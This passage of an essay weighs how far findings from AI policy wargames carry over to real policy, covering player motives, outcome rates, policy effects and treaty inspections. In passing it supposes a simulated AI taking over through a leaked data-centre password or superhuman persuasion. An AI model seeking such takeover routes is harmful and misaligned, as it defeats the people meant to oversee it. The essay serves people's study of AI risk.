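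The warning is only as credible as its least credible step. If a simulated AI takes over because a player gave it the password to a data centre, readers can judge whether a real employee might do that. They have much less basis for judging a takeover that depends on a ruling about superhuman persuasion.

Gaps that a game reveals in a plan carry over almost as well, and are often more useful because officials can check for them. Players in RAND's European cabinets realised that they had no independent way to assess an AI model. A real ministry could check for the same problem by asking who on its staff could assess a model and what access they would get. Such a finding carries over only if the players worked from something close to the real plan.

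Players' reasons for their actions need more careful interpretation. A company player who hides a safety memo because she fears nationalisation has identified a motive that real executives might share. Their motives also depend on what they know, what they own and what their lawyers tell them, and she may not have considered any of these. Her explanation is most useful for deciding what to ask people who have held the job. She may also have acted on impulse and found the reason later, so a note written before the action is better evidence than an explanation given at the debrief.

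Findings about how often an ending occurs are much harder to carry over to real policy, because the rate in an AI game depends on the mix of players, the rulings and the odds on the dice. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (Bartels, 2016) gives sponsors the rule of thumb that a wargame is not the best approach if they want a number as the answer.

Even Green's results don't show that the share of groups choosing a decision in a game equals the probability of that decision in reality. In the seven conflicts where the most common decision was correct, about 40 to 90 percent of groups chose it. Testing whether decisions that 60 percent of groups choose happen 60 percent of the time would take dozens of conflicts, and Green had eight.

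Claims about what a policy would cause are the hardest to justify. They require the rate of an outcome both with and without the policy, and a reason to think the difference would hold outside the game. Officials and ordinary people often react similarly to a change in a scenario, so a policy's effect on players' choices may carry over even when the overall rates don't. But its effect on how the game ends also depends on how the designers think the policy works.

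Whether a finding carries over also depends on what the original game was built to study. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, argues that games about fighting near Taiwan can reveal military problems, but analysts should be wary of reusing them to study deterrence or how wars end. Those political questions need different information. CSIS played its Taiwan scenario 22 times, according to Lawfare, but repetition doesn't help with a question the game wasn't built to answer. Similarly, a game that opens in the middle of an AI race can't show whether an earlier treaty would have prevented it.

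Inspections under an AI treaty illustrate the problem. Suppose every human loss in a game comes from a country that cheats without being caught, and the facilitator rules that inspectors catch half of all cheats. Adding inspectors then cuts losses from 50 to 25 percent. If real inspectors would catch only one cheat in ten, losses would fall only to 45 percent. An organiser could run the game 116 times and measure the effect of the facilitator's assumption quite accurately, but she would still need engineers and inspectors to tell her how much cheating they could detect.
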